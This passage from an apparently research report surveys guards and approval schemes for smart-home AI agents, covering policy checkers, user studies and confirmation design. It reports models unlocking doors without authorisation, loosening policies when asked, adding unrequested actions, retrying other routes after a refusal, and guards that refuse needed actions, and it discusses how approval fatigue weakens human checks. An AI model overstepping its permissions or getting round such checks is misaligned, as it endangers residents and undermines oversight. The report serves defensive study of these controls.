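The age condition is 0 ≤ now − t < 30, where t is the time of the reading in seconds. If a resident presses the door button at 18:00:00, a request at 18:00:20 passes, but one at 18:00:30 fails. A reading with a time in the future also fails, since one of the clocks must be wrong. The condition needs a limit because being at home is a state, while a button press is an event. The press shows that somebody was at the door at that moment, so it becomes weaker evidence of their presence as time passes.

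The version condition is cruder because a version number changes after harmless updates as well as important ones, as Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. If every recorded change in the home raises the number, switching on the hall lamp cancels a permission to unlock the door. The researchers recommend checking the relevant facts at the moment of action, as the age and mode conditions do.

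The guard refuses the request if the evidence for any of the first six conditions is missing. Zhan and colleagues say that the guard refuses whenever any field it refers to is missing, but their detailed definition makes an exception for the mode. The policy lists vacation and lockdown as reasons to refuse, and a missing mode matches neither, so it doesn't block the request. Making "the mode is neither vacation nor lockdown" a required condition could fix this, because the guard treats a required condition as failed when its field is missing.

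### Giving the policy to a model

Zhan and colleagues tested how well language models apply these conditions themselves. They prepared 60 states of the home in which the door should stay locked because of a single fault. The fault was a reading that was too old, a missing or unacceptable source for the reading, or a permission with the wrong holder, version or scope. Another 60 states had no faults. A model acted as the lock agent and could read the state, unlock the door or decline. The tools were dummies, so no real lock moved.

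The tests used four open-weight models, which anyone can download. They were mid-sized, with 24 to 70 billion parameters, and compressed to about four bits per parameter to save memory. Two ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes six configurations. The main comparison accounts for 4,320 of the study's 9,510 episodes, and most of the others repeat parts of it with some randomness in the models' answers.

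| How the policy was applied | Unauthorised unlocks carried out, average | Range across configurations | Valid requests not carried out, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 87% | 46–100% | 1% |
| One-line rule | 91% | 83–100% | 4% |
| Full policy in prose | 25% | 7–88% | 17% |
| Separate model as checker | 18% | 3–48% | 9% |

The first two rows overstate the models' failures. Without a rule, the models had no policy to follow. The one-line rule told them to confirm that the resident was home, but in 36 of the 60 faulty states the resident was home and only the permission was wrong, so a model that followed the rule perfectly would still have carried out at least 60 per cent of the unauthorised unlocks. The rise from 87 to 91 per cent comes from one model, Mistral Small. With no rule, it often read the state and then wrote that it lacked the tools to continue, which counted as leaving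 the door locked.

The third row shows a fairer test, because the models were given all seven conditions and told to read the state first. They still unlocked the door in 183 of 720 unauthorised episodes. In 177 of those, the model had read the state that ruled out unlocking. Mistral accounts for 106 of the failures. The table below groups the failures by how the faulty value differed from an acceptable one.

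| Faulty value | Mistral | Other five configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Reading one or two seconds too old | 4 of 4 | 4 of 20 |
| Different capital letters | 8 of 8 | 25 of 40 |
| Extra space or character | 8 of 8 | 16 of 40 |
| Wildcard or partial match | 12 of 12 | 19 of 60 |
| Missing or empty | 16 of 16 | 9 of 80 |
| Clearly different | 58 of 72 | 4 of 360 |

The first four rows are near misses. They caused about half of all failures, but 64 of the 77 failures when Mistral is excluded. Readings just past the limit caused only eight failures, partly because few tests used such readings.

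Near misses are hard for language models because understanding people requires overlooking small differences. A model that treats "Phone" and "phone" as the same word is usually right, but a permission check needs an exact match. To detect an old reading, the model also has to subtract the time of the reading from the current time and compare the result with 30. One model, Gemma, accepted all four of the slightly old readings when it answered directly and none when it reasoned first.

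Some of these failures would do no harm. A reading from "Phone" probably did come from the phone, and a resident detected 31 seconds ago is almost as likely to be there as one detected 29 seconds ago. Others matter more, such as those involving the source "guest_phone", which shows only that a visitor is nearby. If a household considers 30 seconds too strict, it can change the limit to 60, and code will apply the new limit every time. By contrast, with some randomness in their answers, Mistral and Llama each gave different verdicts between runs on 26 of the 60 faulty states.

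The separate checker was a model that received the policy, the state and the request, and returned only "allow" or "deny". The best configuration, Gemma with reasoning, allowed 3 of 120 unauthorised requests and refused no valid ones. Without reasoning, the same model refused 40 per cent of the valid requests. These results apply most directly to homes that run a compressed model on their own hardware. Larger models would probably make fewer mistakes.

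### What the guard adds

Edge SkillGuard is ordinary code that reads the sender's verified identity and the shared state. It never reads the message that comes with a request, so nothing the sender writes can replace a missing reading.

The researchers tested the guard with five policies, covering the front door, a garage entrance, a night lock, a siren and a camera. A program generated 682 requests that broke one or more conditions. The guard let none of them through and passed all 150 valid requests, taking about one millisecond per decision. Models applying the prose policy typically took between 0.4 and 5.4 seconds, depending on the configuration. The front-door policy includes source and age conditions because permissions alone can't show that anybody is home. When the researchers removed those conditions, the guard let through all 24 requests with an old reading or a missing or unacceptable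 source.

The perfect score shows that the code applies its conditions correctly, including at the exact limits, but not that the conditions are the right ones, because the tests counted a state as a violation only if it broke one of them.

The tests also ended before any lock moved. Approved commands wait in an inbox until the lock agent collects them. If the agent is restarting, it might collect a command five minutes after its approval at 18:00:20 and unlock the door after the resident has left. *Approved Too Late* (2026) and *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) both examine decisions that are correct when made but wrong by the time they take effect. Edge SkillGuard could give each approval an expiry time, or the lock agent could repeat the check just before acting. The guard must also check a scheduled action when it is due.

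A guard also has to be in the right place, because it can check only the actions that pass through it. *guardscope* (2026), which makes this point in a study of such controls in software agents, identifies 15 routes from a model's decision to its effect. Edge SkillGuard checks messages between agents. In *SHACR*'s example, the vacuum sets off a motion sensor and a stored rule then unlocks the door. The platform runs that rule itself, so no message would reach the guard. If one did, the guard would refuse it, because a motion sensor isn't an accepted source. To check commands from stored rules, agents and phone apps, the guard has to sit between the platform and the lock.

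### Writing the policy in advance

The models that applied the policy badly were good at translating it into code. Before any requests arrived, Zhan and colleagues gave each of the six configurations the rules in prose, a list of the available fields and a format with seven operations, such as "equals", "is in this list" and "is newer than". Fixed code then checked each translation in three steps:

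1. It confirmed that the policy had a valid format.
2. It confirmed that the policy kept the four permission conditions and added at least one condition about the home.
3. It tested the policy on a state in which the request should pass.

If a translation failed, the model received the error and could try once more. Of the 30 translations, 28 passed at the first attempt and the other two at the second. All 30 matched policies that the researchers had written themselves. Mistral translated all five policies correctly at the first attempt, although it had carried out 88 per cent of the unauthorised unlocks when applying the policy in prose.

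Translation was easier than it would be in most households because the prose already stated every condition, whereas someone who says "Only unlock the door if I'm around" hasn't chosen a time limit. The three checks would also miss some serious mistakes. If a model wrote 300 seconds instead of 30, the format would still be valid, the permission conditions would remain, and the test request would pass. The researchers could detect this by comparing the policy with their own version, but a household wouldn't have one.

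Once a policy is in place, software can make it stricter automatically, but only the owner can approve a looser one. The guard's update check accepts a new policy only if each old condition has a new counterpart that is at least as strict. For example, it accepts lowering the age limit from 30 seconds to 15 or removing the phone from the accepted sources, but rejects raising the limit to 120 seconds. Every configuration loosened the policy when asked to do so for convenience. The update check blocked all 12 of these attempts and accepted all 12 requested changes that made the policy stricter.

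Protection against loosening matters because software may shorten an agent's instructions to save time or money. In *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*, Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026) removed instructions that seemed unnecessary on ordinary, authorised tasks. The agents, some built on frontier models, still completed those tasks with more than 94 per cent of the clauses removed. But all 12 shortened sets of instructions allowed unauthorised actions, because the ordinary tasks never tested the safety conditions. Enforcing those conditions outside the model stopped the unauthorised actions, though one configuration then did too poorly on authorised tasks.

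### Valid commands in the wrong circumstances

A simpler guard checks whether a command is possible. *Speaking to the Edge* (Hewitt, 2026), a doctoral thesis on voice control without cloud services, describes a gatekeeper that compares each command with a list of the home's devices, their settings and the values each setting accepts. The gatekeeper can block one part of a command and let the rest through.

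Hewitt played 390 recorded commands to the complete system, which used a compressed model with 14 billion parameters. The gatekeeper intervened in 35 cases:

| Problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| Value not among the options | 16 |
| Setting that the device doesn't have | 12 |
| Number outside the permitted range | 5 |
| Device that doesn't exist | 2 |

One blocked command would have set an air conditioner to 95, outside its range of 14 to 35°C. Another would have set a window to "locked", when it could only be open or closed. The user probably wanted the window closed, so Hewitt suggests that the gatekeeper could correct small errors or return them to the model.

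Hewitt describes the system as verifiably safe, which is true only in a narrow sense. The gatekeeper's list allows both "locked" and "unlocked" for the front door at any time, whether or not anybody is home. In an earlier test without the gatekeeper, the model responded to a request to guard the home by turning on the camera, locking the front door and setting the garage door to "unlocked". The list would have allowed all three actions. Hewitt proposes adding rules that combine conditions, for example to prevent anyone from disabling the security system at night.

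### Rules about the order of actions

Some errors depend on what the agent has already done. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of actions. A household could use its format to require the agent to look through a door's camera before unlocking that door:

Before(unlock(door = d₁), True, view_camera(door = d₂), d₁ = d₂)

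"True" means that the rule applies to every unlocking, and the last part requires the camera to belong to the same door. Two other forms are After, which requires a later action, and Seq, which requires a particular sequence.

Agent-C keeps a record of every tool call and its result. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C adds it to the record, and a constraint solver tests whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C rejects the call before it runs and has the model try again. It can discard part of a call and continue from there if the model is open-weight, but it has to prompt a commercial model for a whole new call.

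Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on customer service for a shop and an airline, not on homes. Without it, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two leading models from 2025, followed the rules in 71 and 70 per cent of ordinary airline tasks. With it, they followed the rules in every task. So small, compressed models are not the only ones that fail to follow a written policy. Agent-C also raised the share of ordinary shop and airline tasks that the two models completed within the rules, by 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) likewise found that small checks in ordinary code can raise success rates, because an agent can recover more easily from a blocked mistake than from one that has already changed the records.

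Checking only the order of calls isn't enough for a front door. A Before rule accepts any earlier call, so looking through the camera at breakfast would permit unlocking the door at noon. The household would also need a limit on how old the camera check can be, like Edge SkillGuard's age limit. Kamath and colleagues assume that nothing else changes the state that the tools use, but in a home, people and stored rules often change it.

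An After rule could require the agent to lock the door after unlocking it. But if the model stops without doing so, Agent-C records an error and the door stays unlocked. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves more generally that a guard that can only intervene when an agent proposes an action can enforce "never do this", but not "this must eventually happen". To make sure the door locks again, the household needs something that acts by itself, such as a rule that locks the door five minutes after it was unlocked.

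### When refusing is dangerous

Refusing whenever evidence is missing could be dangerous in a fire. Suppose a resident upstairs smells smoke and tells an agent to unlock the front door. Their phone is switched off, and nobody has pressed the door button or passed the camera in the last 30 seconds. Edge SkillGuard refuses the request because it has no recent presence reading and its policy has no rule about smoke. A fire that cuts off the network could leave it with no readings.

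The best protection for people inside is a handle that doesn't depend on the guard. NIH's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020) explains that most electromechanical locks let people out at all times. Workplace rules in the United States require this of exit doors. In a letter about a security lock, OSHA (1981), the workplace safety agency, quotes the federal rule that employees must be able to leave without keys, tools or special knowledge. Washington State Legislature's *Exit doors must be readily opened from the inside* (2018) also bans any device on an exit door that could obstruct an emergency exit if it failed. A household can apply the same principle by letting the guard control electronic commands but never the inside handle. *The Law of Stop* (2026) similarly proposes that equipment run by agents have a manual control that lets anyone present start a safe stop without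 a password.

A handle doesn't help somebody who can't reach the door, and it doesn't let rescuers in. Some buildings therefore use locks that open automatically. According to iDigHardware's trade page *Fail Safe vs Fail Secure When and Where* (2012, since updated), the 2024 International Building Code requires such electrified locks on stairwell doors to release when the fire alarm sounds or the power fails. For homes, Alarm.com's help page *Create a fire-triggered unlocking automation rule* describes a rule that unlocks one door when a sensor detects smoke or carbon monoxide. The householder has to create the rule and turn it on beforehand.

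An exception in the guard wouldn't replace such a rule. Ray's result implies that the guard can allow someone's request to unlock the door, but can't unlock it on its own if everyone is asleep. The household needs both a rule that unlocks the door when the alarm sounds and a guard that allows that command.

This exception is awkward to write in Edge SkillGuard's format because every required condition must hold. If a policy lists a recent presence reading and a smoke alarm, it can't unlock the door on either one alone. The household could instead define a separate action, "emergency unlock", with its own conditions. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for robots. Its guard refuses ordinary actions when evidence is missing or old, but allows a small set of emergency actions approved in advance, such as stopping or releasing a dangerous force. It also requires that the model's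 commands never go straight to the machine if the guard crashes.

With this exception, a false alarm from a smoke sensor while everyone is out unlocks the front door, which violates the property that it must be locked whenever nobody is home. Limiting the emergency action to times when somebody is home would preserve the property, but unlocking the door would again depend on presence readings, which a fire can interrupt. The household has to choose between these risks, ideally before it installs the lock.

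Refusal can cause trouble on ordinary days too. Edge SkillGuard refuses any action that has no policy, so if a household writes a policy only for unlocking the door, the guard will refuse to lock it at night. It might also refuse to switch off a heater because a reading is missing. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a fallback must not create a new hazard, and gives the example of a robot arm that stops while holding a heavy load. A better default would depend on the action. The guard could require evidence to switch a heater on but not to switch it off. The right default for a lock is less clear, because locking a door can shut somebody out.

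Automatic tightening carries a related risk. As Zhan and colleagues describe it, the update check tests whether a new policy is stricter, but not whether any valid request can still pass. Software could therefore reduce the age limit to one second without the owner's approval, and the guard would refuse almost everybody.

### Conditions that nobody wrote

A guard can apply its policy correctly and still produce a result the household doesn't want. A resident at work may want to let in a plumber, but the front-door policy requires a recent sign that a resident is present. A thief can supply that sign by carrying a resident's stolen phone to the door. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the guard can't detect false sensor evidence or make up for a condition missing from the policy.

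A household could easily leave out a condition needed to protect the camera in the example home. One of Edge SkillGuard's five test policies sets nine conditions that an agent must meet before it can stop a camera recording. But an agent trying to save energy would send its command to the smart plug that powers the example camera, so the camera's policy wouldn't apply. If the plug has no policy, the guard refuses the command, but then no agent can operate the plug. Once the household writes a policy that lets agents switch the plug off, the guard will allow it even while everyone is away, unless somebody remembers that the plug powers the camera and adds a condition that someone must be home.

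## What householders can specify, recognise and approve

A guard enforces only the conditions that somebody has written, and in most homes the householder has to write them. McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, tested how well people do this and the other tasks that checking tools leave to them. They surveyed 447 people in the United States who had used smart-home devices. About 83 per cent had no experience in computing, and about 61 per cent had tried automating their own homes. One group of 174 wrote policies, which AutoTap calls properties. The other 273 looked for problem patterns in rules and repaired faulty ones. Both groups answered questions about their goals.

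### Goals that people leave unsaid

Given a list of goals, 92 per cent of participants rated home safety as important and 90 per cent rated home security as important. When the first group described the purpose of their actual or hypothetical rules in their own words, comfort and convenience came up in 69 per cent of the answers and security in 54 per cent, but safety and privacy each came up in fewer than 6 per cent. McCall and colleagues suggest that people take safety and privacy at home for granted, and write rules for comfort.

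If they are right, requests to an agent will have the same gap. Someone who asks for a warm bedroom won't add that the heater must stay off when the house is empty. Many goals are also too vague to check. About a quarter of the answers were as broad as wanting a "comfortable and secure" home, while 59 per cent referred to particular devices.

### Filling in a template

The survey used nine fill-in-the-blank sentences, six of them AutoTap's templates and three from a similar tool called SafeTAP. Most people could choose a suitable one. The share who did was 91 per cent for lights that should blink only when there is smoke and 71 per cent for lights that should never blink for more than half an hour.

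Filling in the blanks was harder. Each participant received a goal and a template that could express it, and chose states or events from menus.

| Goal | Correct, all templates | Easiest template | Hardest template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows closed when it rains | 74% | "I [always/never] want …" (98%) | "… and … should [always/never] occur together" (37%) |
| Dryer off until 5pm | 51% | "… should [always/never] be active while …" (75%) | "… should [always/never] happen within … after …" (12%) |
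| Room cooler than 73°F at night | 28% | "… should [always/never] be active" (62%) | "Whenever … make sure that …" (0%) |

Nobody managed to express the night-time temperature with "Whenever … make sure that …". The first blank in that template takes an event, but night is a state that lasts for hours, so this may be another case of the familiar confusion between events and states. However, "whenever" was among the favourites when people chose the most natural-sounding wording.

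Everyone who used the "always occur together" template for the windows got the rule wrong, apparently because they read it as "if it rains, the windows are closed". The template also requires the reverse, so the windows could be closed only when it was raining.

If an agent filled in the template, people wouldn't have to use the menus. But someone who believes that rain and closed windows should "always occur together" would presumably approve that sentence if an agent wrote it, and the software would then check something they didn't mean.

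### Recognising a bad combination of rules

In the next part of the survey, participants read a definition and an example of a problem pattern, then tried to pick which of four rule sets contained it, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. For about half the patterns, they repeated the task with new rules. The table gives the patterns that correspond to errors discussed earlier.

| Pattern | Correct, first round | Correct, second round |
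|---|---|---|
| Condition bypass | 83% | not tested |
| Loop | 81% | 47% |
| Duplicate | 71% | 80% |
| Secrecy violation | 67% | 71% |
| Condition block | 57% | not tested |
| Action still running | 52% | 15% |
| Conflict | 51% | 48% |
| Integrity violation | 48% | 4% |
| Chain | 37% | not tested |
| Missing reversal | 30% | 46% |

The large drops between rounds show that scores depend heavily on the particular rules, so a single score is a poor guide to a whole class. Even so, people did well when they only had to compare the wording of two rules, and badly when they had to work out what one rule would set off, how long an action would last or who else could cause it. They also overestimated their own understanding, as 58 per cent called chains easy to understand but only 37 per cent found the chain.

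People often didn't object to the patterns either. For every pattern, at least 49 per cent said that they would "rarely" or "sometimes" want it in their own rules. That figure overstates approval, since somebody who would "rarely" want a loop is hardly in favour of loops. Still, only 31 per cent always wanted to avoid loops, and only 41 per cent always wanted to avoid rules with opposite actions. Some participants may have had a use for the patterns in mind, and others may not have seen the danger. Most said they would use a tool that found such patterns.

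### Violations that harm nobody

A study of real rules suggests that this tolerance is often reasonable. In *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020) collected 732 applets from 28 people and automatically analysed how information flowed through them. The analysis flagged 57 per cent of the applets as possible secrecy or integrity violations. The researchers then considered what each applet was for, using its title and the owner's answers about who could see the files involved, and judged that only about a tenth of the possible secrecy violations and just under a fifth of the possible integrity violations could do serious harm.

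Many flagged rules wrote to a spreadsheet or folder, which would leak information if other people could open it. Every owner the researchers asked about such files said that nobody else could. Other rules used an action that can email anyone, but their titles showed that the owners were emailing themselves. Of the possible integrity violations, 64 per cent only added to a log or notified the owner.

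Some rules did deserve a warning. One disarmed a security system on a spoken command that somebody might shout from outside. Others switched on a waffle iron or cat heaters, which could start a fire. Many rules also recorded when relatives, friends and neighbours came and went, possibly without their knowledge, a kind of harm the analysis missed entirely.

The participants were enthusiasts from home-automation forums, and 27 of the 28 were men, so other households may have different rules. Still, an agent that asked these people about every flagged rule would have asked about more than half of their rules, and at least four in five of the questions would have been pointless.

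### What helps people repair a rule

The last part of the survey compared three levels of explanation. A mock tool told some participants only which rule was at fault, or that a rule was missing. Others also learned the state of the home when the problem arose. A third group saw a full trace of the devices' starting state and every event that led to the problem.

When an existing rule was wrong, the extra information made no significant difference. Across the three groups, 80 per cent repaired a rule about a door lock and 53 per cent repaired one about temperature. It did matter when a rule was missing:

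| Explanation | Wrote the missing temperature rule | Wrote the missing window rule |
|---|---|---|
| A rule is missing | 62% | 19% |
| A rule is missing, and the state in which the home needs it | 73% | 50% |
| Full trace of events | 57% | 20% |

The full trace contained the useful state but helped participants no more than simply telling them that something was missing, presumably because they had trouble finding the relevant fact in it. Experience with rules or computing made little difference to most of the survey tasks.

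Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello (2019), in *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules*, tested warnings with an optional simulation. Their program, EUDebug, checks each new rule against the stored ones and reports loops, contradictory actions and duplicates. Users can then press a button to simulate the rules step by step. Fifteen students with no programming experience entered 12 prepared rules, which produced five problems. For each problem, they decided whether to keep the rule that caused it.

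| Problem | Discarded the rule, of 15 | Opened the simulation, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Two rules switch a lamp on and off at once | 14 | 5 |
| Locking the office door sets off a chain that unlocks it | 15 | 5 |
| Two rules turn on the same lamp, one with changing colours | 3 | 3 |
| Two rules post about the same song | 13 | 8 |
| Three photo services copy one picture in a loop | 12 | 7 |

These look like good decisions, including the one to keep the coloured lamp, but the reasons behind them were less good. Four of the students who rejected the office-door rule considered it alone and didn't mention the chain, and none of the four had opened the simulation. Six of the 15 misunderstood the photo loop, including three who rejected it. Two students, for instance, thought the picture would appear twice, when the loop would repeat forever. The study had no group without warnings, so it doesn't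 show how many of these rules people would have rejected anyway.

### From writing rules to reviewing them

When an agent writes the rules, the householder becomes a reviewer. Zhang and colleagues saw the effects of this change when they compared manual debugging with tools that proposed repairs. People working by hand were confused about triggers and conditions in 21 of 50 sessions, and they failed in all 21. People using the tools were confused about as often, but they could pick a good repair without fully understanding it, and they reached a correct one in 26 of the 43 sessions where the confusion appeared.

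Participants also made errors when reviewing suggested repairs. They misread something, such as "outside" as "office", in 46 of the 100 sessions with tools but in only one of the 50 manual sessions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people read statements less accurately when they haven't written them. In ten sessions, participants rejected every correct repair they were offered. One rejected a repair that would have kept a blind closed, because she thought an extra condition would make the rule run more often.

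The tools also offered a preview of what each repair would have changed in the home's recent history. The interviewers had explained it beforehand, but participants looked at it in only nine of the 100 sessions. This and the low use of EUDebug's simulation suggest that any fact the decision depends on should appear in the question itself, because many people won't open another screen to find it.

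A conversational assistant can warn about a risk while the person is still describing the rule. In *SecureTAP* (Di Serio, Gallo and Paternò, 2025), GPT-4o turns a request into a rule, and a separate GPT-4o check compares the rule with six categories of risk before the assistant saves it. If somebody asks the assistant to switch off the burglar alarm when their phone joins the home Wi-Fi, it warns that a thief with the phone could get into the home and suggests a second check, such as a fingerprint.

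Fifteen volunteers wrote rules before and after a session with the assistant. One included a safety condition in the rule for airing a hot house before the session, and ten did afterwards. For the rule that turns off the lights and lowers the blinds in an empty house, the number rose from one to three. The session included a task about opening windows on a hot day but nothing about blinds, so the smaller rise is probably the better guide to how people would write rules the session didn't cover. Di Serio and colleagues also report that the assistant raised too many concerns, even about rules that already had suitable conditions, and that some users ignored its advice.

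### How often people approve a bad request

People who see too many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. The best measurements come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, whose users approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That doesn't prove they aren't reading the requests, since most are harmless.

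Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. However, Anthropic was arguing that this check should replace manual approval, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a householder would.

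A home agent would probably send far fewer requests than a coding agent, which should reduce fatigue. It wouldn't remove the problem, because five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even early on.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or tiredness rather than trust. An agent that learns preferences from past use, as IoTGPT does, should therefore be careful about treating a series of quick approvals as a preference.

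### Which actions to ask about

*SMH-Bench* instructs its agents to act if a request has one reasonable interpretation and to ask a single question if it has several. This would prevent the mistake with the two lights, but a clear request can still be dangerous. "Unlock the front door" is clear in a home with one front door, so the agent would unlock it without asking.

Another policy is for the model to ask the householder first when a mistake would be hard to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action is recoverable, with stronger warnings if it isn't. In the example home, the model wouldn't need to ask under this policy before operating a lamp or the vacuum. It would need to ask before unlocking the door, since locking it again doesn't remove somebody who has walked in, and before cutting the camera's power, since the missing footage can't be recovered.

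Householders could also decide in advance which kinds of action to allow. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who weren't software professionals. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action, and another relied on a model to review them. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

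The group with rules had the weakest protection, blocking about 40 per cent of the excess actions. That was 20 percentage points less than the group that judged every action and 14.5 points less than the automatic reviewer. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and then they usually said yes. People had approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went through.

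People did better than the automatic reviewer in Yan's study but far worse than it in Anthropic's. The mix of requests may explain much of this difference. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were excessive, so participants had reason to stay alert, whereas Anthropic hid one bad command among routine ones. Requests in a home are more like those in Anthropic's test. This is a reason to settle as many cases as possible in code, and to ask people only when the answer depends on something the code can't determine.

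### What the question should show

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) varied the content of the request itself in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The recipient and the tool are permitted, but the file contains the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats.

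| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the command as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

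Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further benefit of stating the consequence instead of showing a log is less certain. After adjustment, the improvement from this step was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. Stating the consequence gave no advantage when a violation depended on several linked steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with either format.

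The same choice arises when an agent proposes to save energy in the example home by switching off the camera's plug. It could ask about the command, "Switch off the smart plug?", or add the resulting state, that the plug will stay off until somebody switches it on. Most people would hesitate only if told the consequence: "The camera gets its power from this plug, so it will stop filming while everyone is out."

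Without a record that the plug powers the camera, software can't write that last sentence, and the householder approves a harmless-looking request about a plug. Hossain and colleagues found this limit in their own system, whose monitor detected 89.2 per cent of the violations in a separate test. Nobody would have been shown the rest. Their system also takes the details from a record of the command rather than from the agent's description of it, since an agent that has misunderstood the request would describe its action wrongly too.

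### "Unlock the door?"

Suppose Maya, a resident, is at work and tells the agent at noon, "Let Sam in when he gets home from school." At 3:40, Sam's phone joins the home Wi-Fi. Nobody else is in, and the household's guard doesn't accept a phone alone as proof of who is outside. It sends Maya a question instead of refusing automatically.

If the question is "Unlock the front door?", Maya has good reason to say yes, because she asked for this and it is the time she expected. Her answer gives the guard no new evidence, since it repeats what she said at noon, and it would let in a thief who had taken Sam's phone.

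A better question would be: "Sam's phone is at the house, but nothing shows who is carrying it. Nobody else is home. Have you spoken to Sam? If you confirm it's him, the door will unlock." Maya could answer "Yes, it's Sam" or "I don't know", and the door would stay locked if she chose the second or didn't reply. She can check where Sam is more reliably than the software can, because she can ring him and ask.

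Ordinary code could produce this question, because the guard has already identified which condition failed. Each condition would need a sentence explaining the missing fact and suggesting how to find it out. No experiment has tested this wording. The closest support is McCall and colleagues' result for missing rules, where describing the relevant state raised success from 19 to 50 per cent for the window, but showing the full trace didn't raise it. Maya can still press "Yes, it's Sam" without ringing him, but she would then be asserting something she doesn't know rather than agreeing to something she wants.

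### How long an approval lasts

Maya's approval covers only that door and lasts a minute or two. If the lock is offline and reconnects at five o'clock, her approval shouldn't open the door, because Sam may have gone to a friend's house. Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the exact details the person reviewed, and check again if those details change.

Many products offer an "always allow" button so that users have fewer questions to answer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that pressing it silently widens what the agent may do. If Maya pressed the button, her judgement about Sam on one afternoon would become a standing permission for anybody with his phone.

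Approval should have different limits for each of the three kinds of agent output, though this too is reasoning rather than a tested design. Approval of a direct command should work once and expire quickly. Approval of a scheduled action should hold only while the facts stated in the question remain true. A resident who agrees at noon to start the vacuum at three "because nobody will be home" hasn't agreed to run it while a visitor is asleep on the sofa. Approval of a stored rule should cover only its exact text, so any edit should require a new approval. Since the rule will run when nobody is there to ask, any fact that mattered to the approval has to be written into the rule as a condition.

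A system can also ask less often by having householders approve a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 per cent of single requests. They may read plans more carefully or have more opinions about them. A household plan such as "close the window, switch off the heater, lock the door" is short enough to read, and it lets householders see the extra actions that agents tend to add.

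A refusal also needs a scope. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of the agent's requests, and each time the agent tried another way. This is useful if the person objected only to that step. But if Maya refuses to unlock the front door because she doesn't know who is outside, the agent must not offer to open the garage instead.

### What products do about locks

According to Google's help page, when the Gemini phone app can't carry out an action on a security device, such as unlocking a door, it opens the Google Home app or links to it so that the person can complete the action there. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a Google community specialist says the same restriction covers garage doors, but that the older Google Assistant still supports such actions.

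Homey's *Enable PIN Protected Devices for Google Assistant*, a help page from a maker of smart-home hubs, describes how a householder can set a four-digit PIN that the older Google Assistant asks for before it operates locks, alarms or garage doors. The change to Gemini has disrupted this for at least one manufacturer. The lock maker Nuki says Google Home's voice commands currently can't lock or unlock its doors, because Gemini can't handle the PIN. Losing the lock command is inconvenient and does little for security, since locking a door seldom gives anyone access.

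A PIN shows that the speaker is allowed to unlock the door but provides no information about the situation, so Maya could enter hers correctly and still admit the thief. Opening a separate app gives her a moment to think, but it doesn't show her who is outside either.

These protections also depend on how the agent connects to Home Assistant. The built-in interface keeps language models from performing administrative tasks. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose developers found that interface too limited, so they used another one that gave the agent a privileged user's access. They also left critical devices out of their test home. A developer who connects an agent this way would probably have to build any confirmation into its tools.

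### Errors a person can catch, and errors that only change hands

A confirmation catches an error when the householder knows something the software doesn't and the question reminds them of it. If they have to work out what the rules will do before they can answer, the question only passes the problem to them. The table sorts the 13 classes of error, and the unrequested actions that agents add, by whether a confirmation would be likely to catch them. This sorting is an inference from the studies above, because nobody has tested confirmations on each class separately.

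| Error | What the question would have to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Action nobody asked for | Each action that the request didn't mention | Caught |
| Missing action | The doors or devices that the plan leaves out | Caught |
| Missing reversal, or safe default assumed | How long the heater will stay on or the door unlocked | Caught |
| Missing trigger or condition | A situation in which the rule would fail to run, or run unwanted | Caught, if software can find the situation |
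| Conflict | The stored rule that does the opposite | Caught, if software can find the rule |
| Secrecy violation | Who will receive the information | Caught |
| Event and state confused, or time window misread | What the rule would do on an example day | Often passed on |
| Chain | The final effect, such as an unlocked door | Passed on, unless software traces the chain |
| Integrity violation | Who else could cause the action | Often passed on |
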